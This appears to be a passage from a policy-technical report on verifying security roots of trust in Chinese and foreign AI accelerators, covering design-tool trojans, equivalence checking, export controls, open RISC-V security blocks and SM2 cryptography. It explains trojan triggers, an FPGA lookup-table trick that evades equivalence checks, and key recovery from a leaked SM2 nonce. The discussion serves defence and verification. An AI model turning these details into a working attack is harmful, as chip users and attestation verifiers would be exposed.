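Engineers write most of a chip as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies the values that the circuit stores and how it computes the next ones. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on evading trojan detectors, explains that software turns this code into a netlist, a list of gates and their connections. Another program places the gates, routes the wires and produces a layout file. The factory uses this file to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit on silicon.

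*Trojans in Early Design Steps* (Polian, Becker and Regazzoni) distinguishes tools that create the circuit from tools that check it. A malicious creation tool could add something to the chip, and a malicious checking tool could fail to report the addition. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) describes the possible damage at each step. The table draws on both papers, except for its last row.

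| Step | What the tool does | What a compromised tool could do | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level synthesis, where used | Turns a program into RTL | Add hidden logic | Comparing the RTL with the specification |
| Logic synthesis | Turns RTL into a netlist | Add or change gates | Formal equivalence checking |
| Test insertion | Adds circuits for testing finished chips | Add a hidden debug port | Reviewing the test circuits |
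| Physical design | Produces the layout | Add cells or wires | Comparing the layout with the netlist |
| Timing analysis | Checks that signals arrive in time | Pass a circuit that will fail | A second timing tool |
| Mask preparation | Adjusts shapes to offset optical distortion | Change shapes after the last design check | Imaging the finished chip |

### A trigger and an effect

A hardware trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the effect that follows. Polian and colleagues list triggers such as a rare value, a sequence of inputs, low voltage or chip ageing. The payload might shut the chip down, change its behaviour, leak data or weaken the random-number generator. A weakened generator would be especially harmful for attestation, because whoever planted the trojan might be able to guess the signing keys the chip generates.

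Consider a circuit for secure boot that compares the hash of a firmware key, h, with the hash in the eFuses, f. A trojan could make the circuit output a match whenever a 64-bit field in the firmware's header, x, holds a secret value, s:

original: match = (h = f)

altered: match = (h = f) or (x = s)

Anyone who knows s can now start firmware signed with their own key. For every other value of x, the chip behaves correctly. The addition needs only about a hundred gates, and an accelerator has billions of transistors.

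A 64-bit field has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. At a billion random tests a second, going through that many takes

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

A year of such testing would have about a 0.17% chance of hitting s. Testing every value of a 32-bit trigger would take only 4.3 seconds, so an attacker has good reason to choose a longer one. Whole-chip simulations also run far slower than a billion tests a second.

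Experiments support the arithmetic. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help insert trojans into a range of RTL designs. Large-scale random simulation found none, but each trojan worked when triggered. Detectors that examine a circuit's structure instead of its behaviour can also miss trojans. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) planted trojan-like patterns in large netlists, and the machine-learning detectors it tested failed to find them.

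### Has a design tool ever inserted a trojan?

In a laboratory demonstration, *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* (Pilato, Basu and colleagues, 2018) compromised an open-source tool that turns programs into RTL. According to the paper's 2019 abstract, the tool inserted three kinds of trojan, which slowed a circuit, drained energy or weakened cryptography. The third kind is the most relevant here because a root of trust depends on its cryptographic circuits.

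*Malicious LUT* (2016) describes a subtler attack on FPGAs, chips that the owner configures by loading a file called a bitstream. An FPGA builds its logic from lookup tables, which in this case use four inputs to select one of 16 stored bits. The attackers connected all four inputs to the same signal, so that only the first and last bits could be selected, and used the other 14 to build the trigger. The circuit remained formally equivalent to its source code until the place-and-route tool wrote the bitstream, after which the trojan was permanently active. *Malicious Routing*, by Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner, later described a way to evade checks on the bitstream itself.

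These FPGA attacks show why a check has to cover the last file a tool writes, although they don't transfer directly to an accelerator like Ascend, whose circuits are fixed at the factory.

Hashmat and colleagues attacked Yosys, an open-source logic synthesis tool, in three ways. They replaced a compression library with one that secretly copied the design, redirected Yosys to an empty or fake input file, and inserted an invalid line into the design. The invalid line produced a malformed netlist that made later steps fail, so engineers would have noticed it. None of the attacks produced a working trojan. The researchers also combined known software and hardware attacks in a model to identify 717 possible attacks, and rated only 60 highly feasible.

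A commercial tool that infected many different chips would be much harder to build. Polian and colleagues explain that it would have to recognise the right circuit in an unfamiliar design, generate a suitable payload and hide it from every later check, all without human help. They found no research that describes in detail how to build such a tool.

They also think a major supplier is unlikely to try, even under pressure from its government, because discovery would devastate its business. An intruder who breaks into a chip designer's network and swaps one module of a tool has much less to lose. A Chinese maker should therefore worry about its own network as well as about Synopsys.

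### What formal equivalence can prove

Formal equivalence checking can find the 64-bit trigger without trying every value. The checker takes the circuit before and after synthesis and asks whether any input makes their outputs differ. For the secure boot example, the two differ only when

h ≠ f and x = s

The checker analyzes the gates, so it can derive s from the altered circuit instead of guessing it. If it proves that no input makes the original and synthesized circuits produce different outputs, the synthesis tool has not changed the circuit's logical function.

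Polian and colleagues warn that equivalence checkers can't handle circuits of every size, and that simplifying a large circuit may remove the trojan from the comparison. The check also passes if the trojan is already in the RTL, whether an employee wrote it or it came with an IP core, because both versions contain it. Finding such a trojan requires comparing the RTL with the specification, which is often incomplete, or reading the code carefully.

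Layout changes are easier to catch, since standard software compares the finished layout with the netlist. But a compromised design system could skip that comparison or falsify its result.

A chip designer can reduce its dependence on any one tool by running the checks with software from another supplier. *TPAD* (2015) proposes also adding circuits to the chip that check its calculations while it runs. The designer processes the main circuit and the checking circuits separately, so no tool has access to both and a malicious tool can't easily make them agree. The method assumes the original RTL is clean, so although it protects a maker from its tools, it doesn't protect a foreign verifier from the maker.

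### China's dependence after the 2025 restrictions

This dependence leaves China exposed to US export controls, which the United States briefly tightened in May 2025. BIS sent letters to the three main suppliers. Cadence needed a licence to supply certain EDA software and technology to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users elsewhere. The stated reason was the risk of military use, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

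The letters to Siemens and Cadence were dated 23 May, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). BIS withdrew the restrictions on Synopsys on 2 July. Cadence began restoring access, according to *BIS rescinds is-informed letter restrictions for chip design, energy companies* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Siemens said it had resumed sales and support (Ma and Zhong, *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*, 2025).

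The withdrawal didn't remove the older controls on companies on the US Entity List, such as Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads. In its August 2026 financial targets, Synopsys (2026) assumed no further changes to export controls or Entity List restrictions. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls on advanced chips, but the highlights in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cover data centres, chip designers and manufacturers, and don't mention EDA tools.

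Empyrean, China's leading EDA supplier, has been making acquisitions to fill gaps in its design tools. It plans to pay about 219 million yuan for control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in optimising digital logic (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition*). Its latest deals also target verification and the placement and routing of circuits (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). Accelerators are mostly digital logic, so these gaps directly affect their design.

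Empyrean already has products for analogue circuits, display panels, digital design and manufacturing. udn's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道* (2026) reports that Empyrean's new AI system designed more than 200 standard cells in a test on an open-source processor. Of these, 118 helped, and the system raised the processor's top speed from 1.81 to 1.83 GHz. This modest gain on one processor doesn't show that Empyrean's tools can take a large accelerator from RTL to layout. udn also names UniVista, X-Epic and Xpeedic among the Chinese companies with AI-based design products.

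Huawei has a more direct interest in Qiyunfang, which Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* describes as a subsidiary of Huawei and the equipment maker SiCarrier. In October 2025 Qiyunfang claimed to have more than 20,000 engineers as users, but nobody has independently verified the figure. Peking University researchers have built a prototype tool for Huawei's planned chips with several layers of logic, and they report 30% less internal wiring in early tests.

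China can therefore replace some foreign tools, but the public evidence doesn't show a complete Chinese toolset for the most advanced accelerators. Another cut-off could delay new designs. It would have less effect on root-of-trust designs, which are small and don't need the most advanced process.

### Beijing's case against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, and to submit supporting material. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature, according to TRT World (2025).

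In a statement to the Associated Press, Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control" them (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

The CAC's suspicion had a political basis. That May, US Representative Bill Foster had proposed a bill to make Nvidia build tracking into its chips, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025). But the bill isn't evidence that the H20 already had such a function, and the CAC's statement didn't name the experts or identify a circuit, command or test result. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because outsiders can't inspect the whole chip.

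The dispute continued after the H20 with the more powerful H200. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) says the independent tests that the United States requires before H200 exports are meant to verify the chip's performance. Passing them therefore wouldn't answer Beijing's question about backdoors.

The newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the H200 in January 2026, and that by April Nvidia had no revenue from H200 sales in China. Jordamøn attributes the block to Beijing's desire to steer demand towards Chinese suppliers. If that is right, a verifier cannot infer from the block whether anyone found a backdoor. The article also describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill it dates to March 2026, which would put tracking technology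 in exported chips.

### Western suspicion of Huawei

Western governments came to distrust Huawei mainly because of its telephone network equipment. Britain had unusually good access, because Huawei funded a centre in Banbury where staff examined its products under official oversight. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering, but Britain's cyber-security agency didn't believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it had reviewed matched the software running in British networks. A chip verifier has the same problem confirming that finished silicon matches the RTL it has reviewed.

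In 2020 Britain nevertheless ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US limits on Huawei's use of American software and technology to design and manufacture chips had made the company's future products harder to assess. The decision shows distrust and concern about supply, but it isn't evidence that anyone found a trojan.

The best-known public allegation about hardware from China concerns other companies. Bloomberg reported that rogue manufacturers had modified computer motherboards. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes the case as alleged. The companies involved denied it, and no one appears to have publicly produced an altered board.

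There appears to be no published evidence of a hardware trojan in Ascend chips. The May 2025 US warning about using them concerned likely export violations, not hidden circuits. The US and Chinese governments can each point to the other's motive and opportunity, but neither has published a test showing a backdoor in the other country's accelerators.

### Could a tool supply or check a root of trust?

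A foreign government can't add a usable root of trust through a design tool. Even if it ordered an American supplier to covertly insert the necessary circuit, each chip would need its own secret, and someone at the factory would have to certify the matching public key. Firmware would also have to pass the verifier's nonce to the circuit and send back the report. The Chinese maker controls all of these steps. A tool could at most add a trojan, and if Chinese makers discovered it, they would have a strong reason to abandon American software.

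Licensing a tool only to companies that promised to include an attestation block would be little better. The buyer could defeat that condition as easily as one in an IP licence, and the tool supplier wouldn't normally see the finished design.

Tools are more useful for verification if the maker cooperates. A foreign laboratory could then trace the root of trust from readable code to silicon:

1. The maker gives the laboratory the RTL for the root of trust and the circuits that feed it measurements, and the laboratory looks for hidden functions.
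2. Two equivalence checkers, ideally one American and one Chinese, compare the RTL with the netlist.
3. The laboratory compares the netlist with the layout.
4. It images chips chosen at random and compares them with the layout.

A change would go undetected only if both rival checkers missed it, which neither government's suppliers could easily arrange alone. The laboratory would still have to trust its own reading of the RTL, and the process wouldn't show whether the factory had copied the keys. The process also depends on a good Chinese checker, and verification is one of the gaps Empyrean is trying to fill.

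Beijing may also restrict what a chipmaker can share with foreigners. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies and required exporters to register transfers of them in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) includes chip design among the affected subjects. If the final list covers accelerator designs, a Chinese company might need official permission to show a foreign laboratory even the RTL for its root of trust.

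## Could RISC-V replace licensed security blocks?

Several root-of-trust designs have their RTL published online, and the best known run on RISC-V, a free alternative to Arm's instruction set. A Chinese chipmaker could use one without a foreign licence that somebody might withdraw, and a foreign laboratory could read the design without asking the chipmaker or Beijing for the RTL.

### Three kinds of openness

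RISC-V is an open instruction set, a public list of the commands that a processor understands. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010. Anyone can use it for free, and designers who do so don't have to publish anything. Nuclei, a Chinese company, sells licences for its RISC-V cores, much as Arm does for Arm cores.

An open core is a processor whose designers have published the RTL. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads one such project, XiangShan, and Alibaba's T-Head published several of its XuanTie cores in 2021. But a core alone can't attest, because it holds no keys.

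An open root of trust adds the circuits and start-up code for keys, signatures and measurements. The two main examples are OpenTitan and Caliptra. Google and its partners spent seven years on OpenTitan, which they first built as a separate chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton are on sale, and Google expects to use OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026.

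An accelerator would do better with a root of trust inside its own package than on a separate chip. CHIPS Alliance's draft specification *Caliptra* explains that a reasonably skilled attacker can get around a separate chip, for example by inserting a device into the wiring between it and the flash memory. Caliptra is a block for use inside data-centre chips, and OpenTitan also has an integrated version, called Darjeeling. According to OpenTitan's *Since 2018*, the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned a root of trust based on it.

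### What is in the block, and what isn't open

| Part | Job | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Small processor core | Runs the security firmware | The design |
| Boot ROM | Holds the first code to run | The code, but usually not the memory circuit |
| Key manager | Derives keys and hides them from software | The design |
| Cryptographic engines | Hash, encrypt and sign | The design |
| Random-number source | Supplies unpredictable bits for keys | The digital processing, but usually not the circuit that produces the noise |
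| Fuse controller | Reads secrets and settings from the eFuses and restricts access to them | The controller, but not the fuses |

The closed parts depend on the manufacturing process, so they come from the foundry or a commercial supplier. For example, documentation hosted by Open Secura describes an open fuse controller on top of a proprietary fuse block. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes one analogue block containing the clocks, voltage regulators, noise source and tamper sensors, and Nuvoton controls most of that block's defences against physical attack. Electronic Design's *Open for Business* quotes an OpenTitan leader who calls this approach "practical, non-ideological". In the final stages, OpenTitan filled the remaining gaps with chip companies' proprietary designs.

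These few closed parts matter because the noise source may generate the chip's secret and the fuses store it. Suppose a dishonest supplier's noise source produces only 2⁴⁰ different secrets. Its output would look random after hashing, and reading the open RTL wouldn't reveal the weakness. But someone who knew how the source worked and could test a million candidates a second would need less than 13 days to try them all.

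### Chinese research and products

Penglai, developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a TEE for RISC-V processors. It relies on standard RISC-V registers that each specify a range of memory and the permitted types of access. A small monitor in the processor's most privileged mode sets these registers so that the operating system can't read the TEE's memory. Similar registers restrict what other devices can read.

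In *Towards Generic RISC-V TEE Ecosystem with Penglai and OP-TEE*, Feng, Shang and colleagues (2024) used part of Penglai to run OP-TEE, a widely used TEE operating system, on boards from Nuclei and Taiwan's Andes. They also found that RISC-V had only one suitable interrupt signal, whereas Arm's interrupt controller has separate signals for protected and ordinary devices. In the Andes prototype, OP-TEE therefore handed every device interrupt to the ordinary operating system, including those from devices that OP-TEE was meant to control.

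Some of this work has gone beyond research. IPADS, the institute behind Penglai, says that Penglai is included in openEuler 24.03 LTS, a Chinese server operating system, and supports chips from Nuclei, SiFive and T-Head. Design & Reuse's *RISC-V TEE "Penglai Enclave" officially entered StarFive chip platform* (2022), a press release, announced it for StarFive's chips. These are the developers' own claims, and software support doesn't show that any server ships with Penglai switched on.

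Nuclei's design is closer to the security module an accelerator needs. It places a small secure core, the N300, beside the main processor. The secure core's boot ROM loads the next firmware, checks its signature and decrypts it, and that firmware does the same for the main processor's first program. But Nuclei licenses its cores commercially, so a foreign laboratory couldn't simply download the design.

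*sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues) builds on Penglai to protect neural processors (NPUs) of the kind found in phones. Its design allows secure and ordinary jobs to run on one NPU at the same time. A monitor on the host processor hashes a secure job's code and compares the hash with the one the user expects. The monitor also checks that the driver has assigned the right arrangement of NPU cores, because a hostile driver could otherwise route intermediate results through a core it controls.

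The researchers tested the hardware with six small models in a simulator running on FPGAs.

| Protection in sNPU | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registers that check each memory transfer | A conventional address-translation unit | No slowdown, compared with almost 20% for a unit with 4 stored translations and almost 10% for one with 32 |
| Ownership tags on the NPU's internal memory | Saving and clearing that memory between tasks | Avoids a slowdown of about 25% when tasks switch most often |
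| Identity checks on data sent between NPU cores | Sending the data through protected main memory | Almost 20% less running time |

The tags needed about 1% more on-chip memory, and the other hardware overhead was negligible. The monitor has 12,854 lines of code, most of them for cryptography, compared with 631,063 in one NPU driver that would otherwise need to be trusted. However, the speed tests left out copying jobs to the NPU and decrypting models, which Feng and colleagues say can happen in advance. The design doesn't defend against side channels or physical attacks, and it relies on a root of trust elsewhere in the chip.

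*SecNPU* adds memory encryption, keeps the key in an on-chip root of trust, and works with various kinds of host processor. In simulation, it started language models up to 1.6 times as fast as earlier protected designs and generated text up to 1.5 times as fast. Neither project is a product.

T-Head's XuanTie cores, by contrast, are used in chips already on sale, and the company has presented an isolation scheme for them called VirtualZone. In August 2024 researchers at Germany's CISPA disclosed GhostWrite, a flaw in the XuanTie C910 that let an ordinary program write anywhere in physical memory. The only way to block it on existing chips is to turn off their vector instructions. The researchers found the flaw by running the same instructions on different chips and comparing the results, so laboratories would still need to test finished chips even if they could read all of the RTL.

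XiangShan is mainly a project to build a fast general-purpose processor. The core doesn't include a root of trust, though a manufacturer could add one beside it. None of this shows whether any Chinese accelerator or server on sale has a RISC-V security controller. Outsiders could identify the instruction set from the firmware of a chip's security module if they could decrypt it.

### Is RISC-V beyond the reach of export controls?

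RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, moved its legal base from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions. Open publication protects Chinese users more than the move does, because US export rules generally don't cover technology that is freely available to the public, and nobody can take back a design that a company has already downloaded.

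Washington could still restrict Americans from working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. In October 2023 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for requiring them to get an export licence first. The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. Reuters reported in March 2025 that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting guidance to promote RISC-V chips nationwide. Either government may have acted since, so a company choosing a design in 2026 should check the current rules.

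Chinese companies would still have OpenTitan and Caliptra under McCaul's proposal, but it could cut them off from the Americans who do much of the work on both. Chinese engineers would then have to fix flaws on their own, and as their copies gradually diverged from the public versions, the verifier would lose part of the benefit of a shared design.

The closed parts are easier to restrict. Nuvoton is Taiwanese and has its own factories in Taiwan and Singapore, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei to a list of companies to which exporters need a permit to sell controlled goods. Huawei could build its own version from the public source, but it would still need design tools, as well as fuses and a noise source for its Chinese foundry's process. RISC-V therefore removes the need for one foreign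 licence, but not these harder dependencies.

### What could both sides compare?

If a Chinese maker built Caliptra into an accelerator, a foreign laboratory invited to check it could use the published code as a clear reference, because CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use that code unmodified. The laboratory would still need the maker's settings. For example, CHIPS Alliance lets the maker substitute its own clock-gating circuit, which switches parts of the block on and off. The laboratory would also have to review the memories, fuses and noise source separately, because they are in a wrapper around the core, according to a presentation by CHIPS Alliance (2025).

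Next, the laboratory could use an equivalence checker to compare the maker's netlist with the public source. Here it might run into a secret. Caliptra's fuses hold the chip's secret in encrypted form, and the hardware decrypts it at start-up:

device secret = Decrypt(obfuscation key, fuse contents)

The obfuscation key can be shared by a whole class of chips or derived from small physical differences between chips. CHIPS Alliance prefers the second. If the maker uses a shared key and builds it into the circuit, the netlist contains a value that is missing from the public source. The checker can allow for an unknown value, but anyone with the netlist could work out the key. The maker has good reason to refuse to share the netlist, because the key protects every chip in the class from someone who reads its fuses.

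The boot ROM looks easier to check. The laboratory compiles the public code, hashes the result and compares it with a hash of the ROM contents in the layout. A hash reported by the chip would be weaker evidence, since a chip could be built to return the expected value. Even a match with the layout might not be enough, because OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes an integrated version that can take ROM patches from the fuses. Two such chips could have identical ROMs and start up differently, so the laboratory would need to see the patches as well.

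Inspectors could then image the silicon and compare it with a layout, but the maker would have to supply that layout, since the public source doesn't include one for the maker's process.

The comparison is least useful where the block connects to the rest of the chip. In Caliptra's "passive" mode, the accelerator's own ROM hashes the first firmware and sends Caliptra the result, so even a perfect copy of Caliptra can sign a false report if the ROM sends a false hash. In "subsystem" mode, Caliptra loads and hashes the firmware of the chip's main security controller before letting it run. A verifier should require this mode, although the maker still designs the circuits that are supposed to stop other firmware from running until Caliptra approves it.

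An open design also can't show who holds the keys. CHIPS Alliance lets the factory generate the chip's secret outside the chip, and the maker's certificate authority endorses each chip's identity. Caliptra does offer a partial remedy. After delivery, the owner can burn new random values into two 16-byte fuse slots, which gives the chip a second identity:

second identity = F(device secret, new random values)

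If inspectors supervised this step, they could register the new public key and reject any other. A factory with a copy of the original secret would still have to guess at least 128 random bits to forge reports under that key. The inspectors would need to be sure they were dealing with the real chip then and that nobody had recorded the new values.

Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart, so a list of current hashes might not show that a vulnerable version ran last week. A separate register therefore accumulates every version run since power-on, as a TPM does. A chip that moved from version A through B to C holds a different value from one that went straight from A to C. The verifier can replay the log and see that B ran, even if code in B tried to erase the evidence.

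### The cost of switching

A Chinese maker couldn't reuse a security certificate for Nuvoton's chip, because a chip with a different layout and manufacturing process is a different product. Existing reviews would still save it some work. For example, NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra for Microsoft in August and September 2023, but later versions need their own review.

Side-channel resistance also has to be tested again on each new chip, because the layout affects what leaks. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, attacked OpenTitan's production silicon with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan. The paper gives no detailed results, and the EAL7 certificate it mentions belongs to the laboratory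 site, not the chip. The open catalogue of tests may be its most useful contribution to a verifier, because a Chinese and a foreign laboratory could run the same attacks on the same accelerator and compare results.

Integration takes work even when the design is free. Google says more than 40,000 tests run on OpenTitan every night, but they don't cover a Chinese maker's wrapper or the rest of its accelerator. The maker may also need to change the start-up sequence, because Caliptra's ROM can store at most eight measurements before its main firmware starts. A chip that exceeds this limit must disable attestation until the next full restart.

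A maker that replaced only the security module would lose little Arm software. Huawei could keep an Ascend chip's Arm-based control processors and put a RISC-V root of trust beside them, though it would have to adapt its security firmware. Replacing the control processors as well would mean porting much more code and, as the OP-TEE work shows, finding substitutes for some of Arm's security features.

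Cryptography could be the most awkward change. Caliptra signs with US-standard algorithms, and under its threat model, any algorithm not approved by NIST, the US standards agency, is assumed to provide no security. A Chinese maker that needed China's SM2 and SM3 algorithms would have to add its own engines and change the boot code. Its chip would then no longer contain the Caliptra that outsiders had reviewed, and both sides would have to examine the new parts from scratch.

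## Can a foreign verifier rely on Chinese cryptography?

Hygon's chips already sign their attestation reports with China's own algorithms, and other Chinese makers may have to do the same to sell to some customers. A foreign verifier needs to know whether the algorithms are sound, whether it can run them without Chinese help, and who controls the signing keys. Most of the problems come from the keys, and few from the algorithms or software.

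### How strong are SM2, SM3 and SM4?

SM2 is a set of elliptic-curve algorithms for signatures, key exchange and public-key encryption. SM3 is a hash function with a 256-bit output, and SM4 is a block cipher with a 128-bit key. In an attestation, the chip hashes its firmware with SM3 and signs the report with SM2. SM4 can encrypt the data a user sends afterwards.

China has published the specifications for SM2, SM3 and SM4. *SM Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (Yang, 2021) noted in March 2021 that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had accepted SM2 signatures and SM3 and was still working on SM4, which it added later that year. Foreign experts have therefore had years to study the specifications.

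Nobody has publicly broken the full version of SM2, SM3 or SM4. Known collision and preimage attacks on SM3 reach about half of its 64 steps, and those on SM4 stop several rounds short of its 32. The best known way to recover an SM2 private key takes around 2¹²⁸ operations, about the same as for P-256, a widely used American curve.

Fewer researchers outside China have tried to break the SM algorithms than AES or SHA-256, so the lack of a published break is slightly weaker evidence of their security. China also doesn't appear to have explained how it chose the constants of the SM2 curve, so a suspicious verifier might wonder whether the designers know of a weakness. The same doubt applies to P-256, whose constants come from an unexplained seed. A hidden weakness in SM2 would also be dangerous for the Chinese government, because Chinese banks and ministries rely on the same curve.

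IETF's *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (2021), the official record of Yang's document, labels the use of these algorithms in TLS "not endorsed by the IETF". The RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards documents, accepted this one as an independent contribution and makes no statement about its value, so the label isn't a finding that the algorithms are weak.

### Checking an SM2 signature by hand

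An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding k copies of a point G gives the point kG. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from kG on a well-chosen curve. The SM2 standard fixes the curve, the point G and the number n of multiples of G before they repeat. The chip's private key is a secret number d, and its public key is the point P = dG.

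The steps below follow OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, in the copies that libreCMC and CentOS host. To sign, the chip picks a fresh random number k and computes:

Z = SM3(signer's identity || curve constants || P)

e = SM3(Z || report)

r = (e + x-coordinate of kG) mod n

s = (k − rd) ÷ (1 + d) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and ÷ means multiplication by an inverse mod n. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier then does the following.

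1. It checks that r and s both lie between 1 and n − 1.
2. It computes e from the identity value Z and the report.
3. It computes t = (r + s) mod n and rejects the signature if t is 0.
4. It computes the point sG + tP.
5. It accepts if e plus that point's x-coordinate equals r, mod n.

This works because P = dG. The verifier's point is therefore (s + (r + s)d)G, which equals (s(1 + d) + rd)G. The chip computed s so that s(1 + d) = k − rd, which leaves kG, the point the chip started from. The verifier computes this point without knowing k or d.

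A toy example shows the arithmetic. It uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with coordinates mod 17, G = (5, 1) and n = 19. The private key is 7, so P = 7G = (0, 6). If e is 4 and the chip picks k = 10, then 10G = (7, 11), so r is 4 + 7 = 11 and s is 13. The verifier computes t = (11 + 13) mod 19 = 5 and then 13G + 5P = (7, 11). It accepts the signature because 4 + 7 equals r. If the operator alters the report so that e becomes 5, the sum is 12 and the verifier rejects it. In the real algorithm, n has 256 bits.

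Everything the verifier uses is public: the curve, the signer's identity, the certificates and the report. It needs no Chinese permission or connection to a Chinese server, but it needs an authentic copy of the maker's root certificate. OpenSSL, Bouncy Castle, Intel's *mbx_sm2_ecdsa_verify* and *sm2 0.13.3* (on docs.rs) all provide code for SM2 signatures, so a cautious verifier can run two libraries and compare the results. *SM2 Digital Signature Algorithm* (Shen and Lee, 2011) contains an English translation of the algorithm, with worked examples that can serve as tests.

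The identity value is the most likely cause of trouble, because a genuine signature fails verification if the chip and the verifier use different identities. Hygon avoids this by storing the identity in the signer's certificate, where its verifying code reads it. US policy could also be an obstacle. NIST hasn't approved the SM algorithms, so a US agency that may use only approved cryptography might need an exemption.

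SM2 has a weak point that the verifier can't inspect. Anyone who learns the k behind a single signature can compute the private key:

d = (k − s) ÷ (r + s) mod n

In the toy example this gives (10 − 13) ÷ 24 = 7 mod 19. A chip with a predictable random-number generator could therefore reveal its key through signatures that look normal. ECDSA, the most common Western equivalent, has the same weakness, so a verifier should worry more about the generator than the choice of algorithm.

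### What Chinese law requires of a chip

The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since January 2020, divides cryptography by what it protects. "Core" and "common" cryptography protect state secrets and are themselves state secrets. "Commercial" cryptography, which includes the published SM algorithms, protects other information, and companies and individuals may use it. If a ministry uses accelerators for secret work, their protection may depend on methods that foreigners are not allowed to see, and a foreign verifier could probably learn nothing from those accelerators.

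The State Council set out the detailed commercial rules in its revised *商用密码管理条例* (2023) ("Commercial Cryptography Regulations"). Most of the duties fall on whoever runs a system, and only a few concern the chip itself.

| Rule | Does it bind an accelerator's security module? |
|---|---|
| Use of the SM standards | Not in general. The state encourages companies to follow its recommended standards. |
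| Testing and certification | Voluntary, unless the product is in the state's catalogue of critical network equipment and security products. It then has to pass before sale. |
| Import and export licences | Only if the product is on the import or export list. Mass-market consumer products are exempt. |
| Graded network protection | Indirectly. Network operators have to use commercial cryptography suited to their system's security level. |
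| Critical infrastructure | Only in use there. The operator needs certified products and state-reviewed algorithms, protocols and key management. |
| State secrets | Only in use there. The operator needs core or common cryptography. |

Huawei could therefore probably sell an ordinary company an accelerator that signs with ECDSA. Its customers in government, finance or energy would have less freedom. The State Council's *关键信息基础设施安全保护条例* (2021) ("Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations") covers important systems in those sectors and in communications, transport, water and the defence industry, as well as other systems whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public. A bank's AI cluster or a large public cloud might qualify.

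Since August 2025, operators of such systems have had to follow the more detailed *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025) ("Provisions on the Use of Commercial Cryptography in Critical Information Infrastructure"), issued by the State Cryptography Administration and two other bodies. Operators must have their cryptography plan assessed before construction, assess the finished system before it goes into service, and repeat the assessment every year. If they change the plan during construction, they must pass a new assessment before continuing. A foreign verifier that wants an extra key or algorithm in the system should therefore ask at the planning stage. Operators that refuse to correct violations face fines of up to 1 million yuan.

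Certification could give the verifier limited evidence about a chip. Inside Privacy's *China Issued the Commercial Encryption Product Certification Catalogue and Certification* explains that the voluntary certificate assures customers only that a product conforms with Chinese standards. Testing laboratories need approval from the State Cryptography Administration (2023), whose rules also let foreign-invested companies apply. A laboratory the verifier trusts could in principle seek approval, but it would have to keep its clients' commercial secrets, so the verifier would still need the chip maker's consent to see the evidence.

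Export control matters less for remote attestation than for sales, because the chip stays in China and only a signed report crosses the border. A maker would need a licence to sell accelerators abroad if their security module were on the export list. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the first list under the new law took effect in January 2021 and covered certain security chips. An applicant must submit the contract, a technical description and proof of the end user and end use. Officials normally have 45 working days to decide, but the most sensitive exports need the State Council's approval.

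### A controller that starts before the processor

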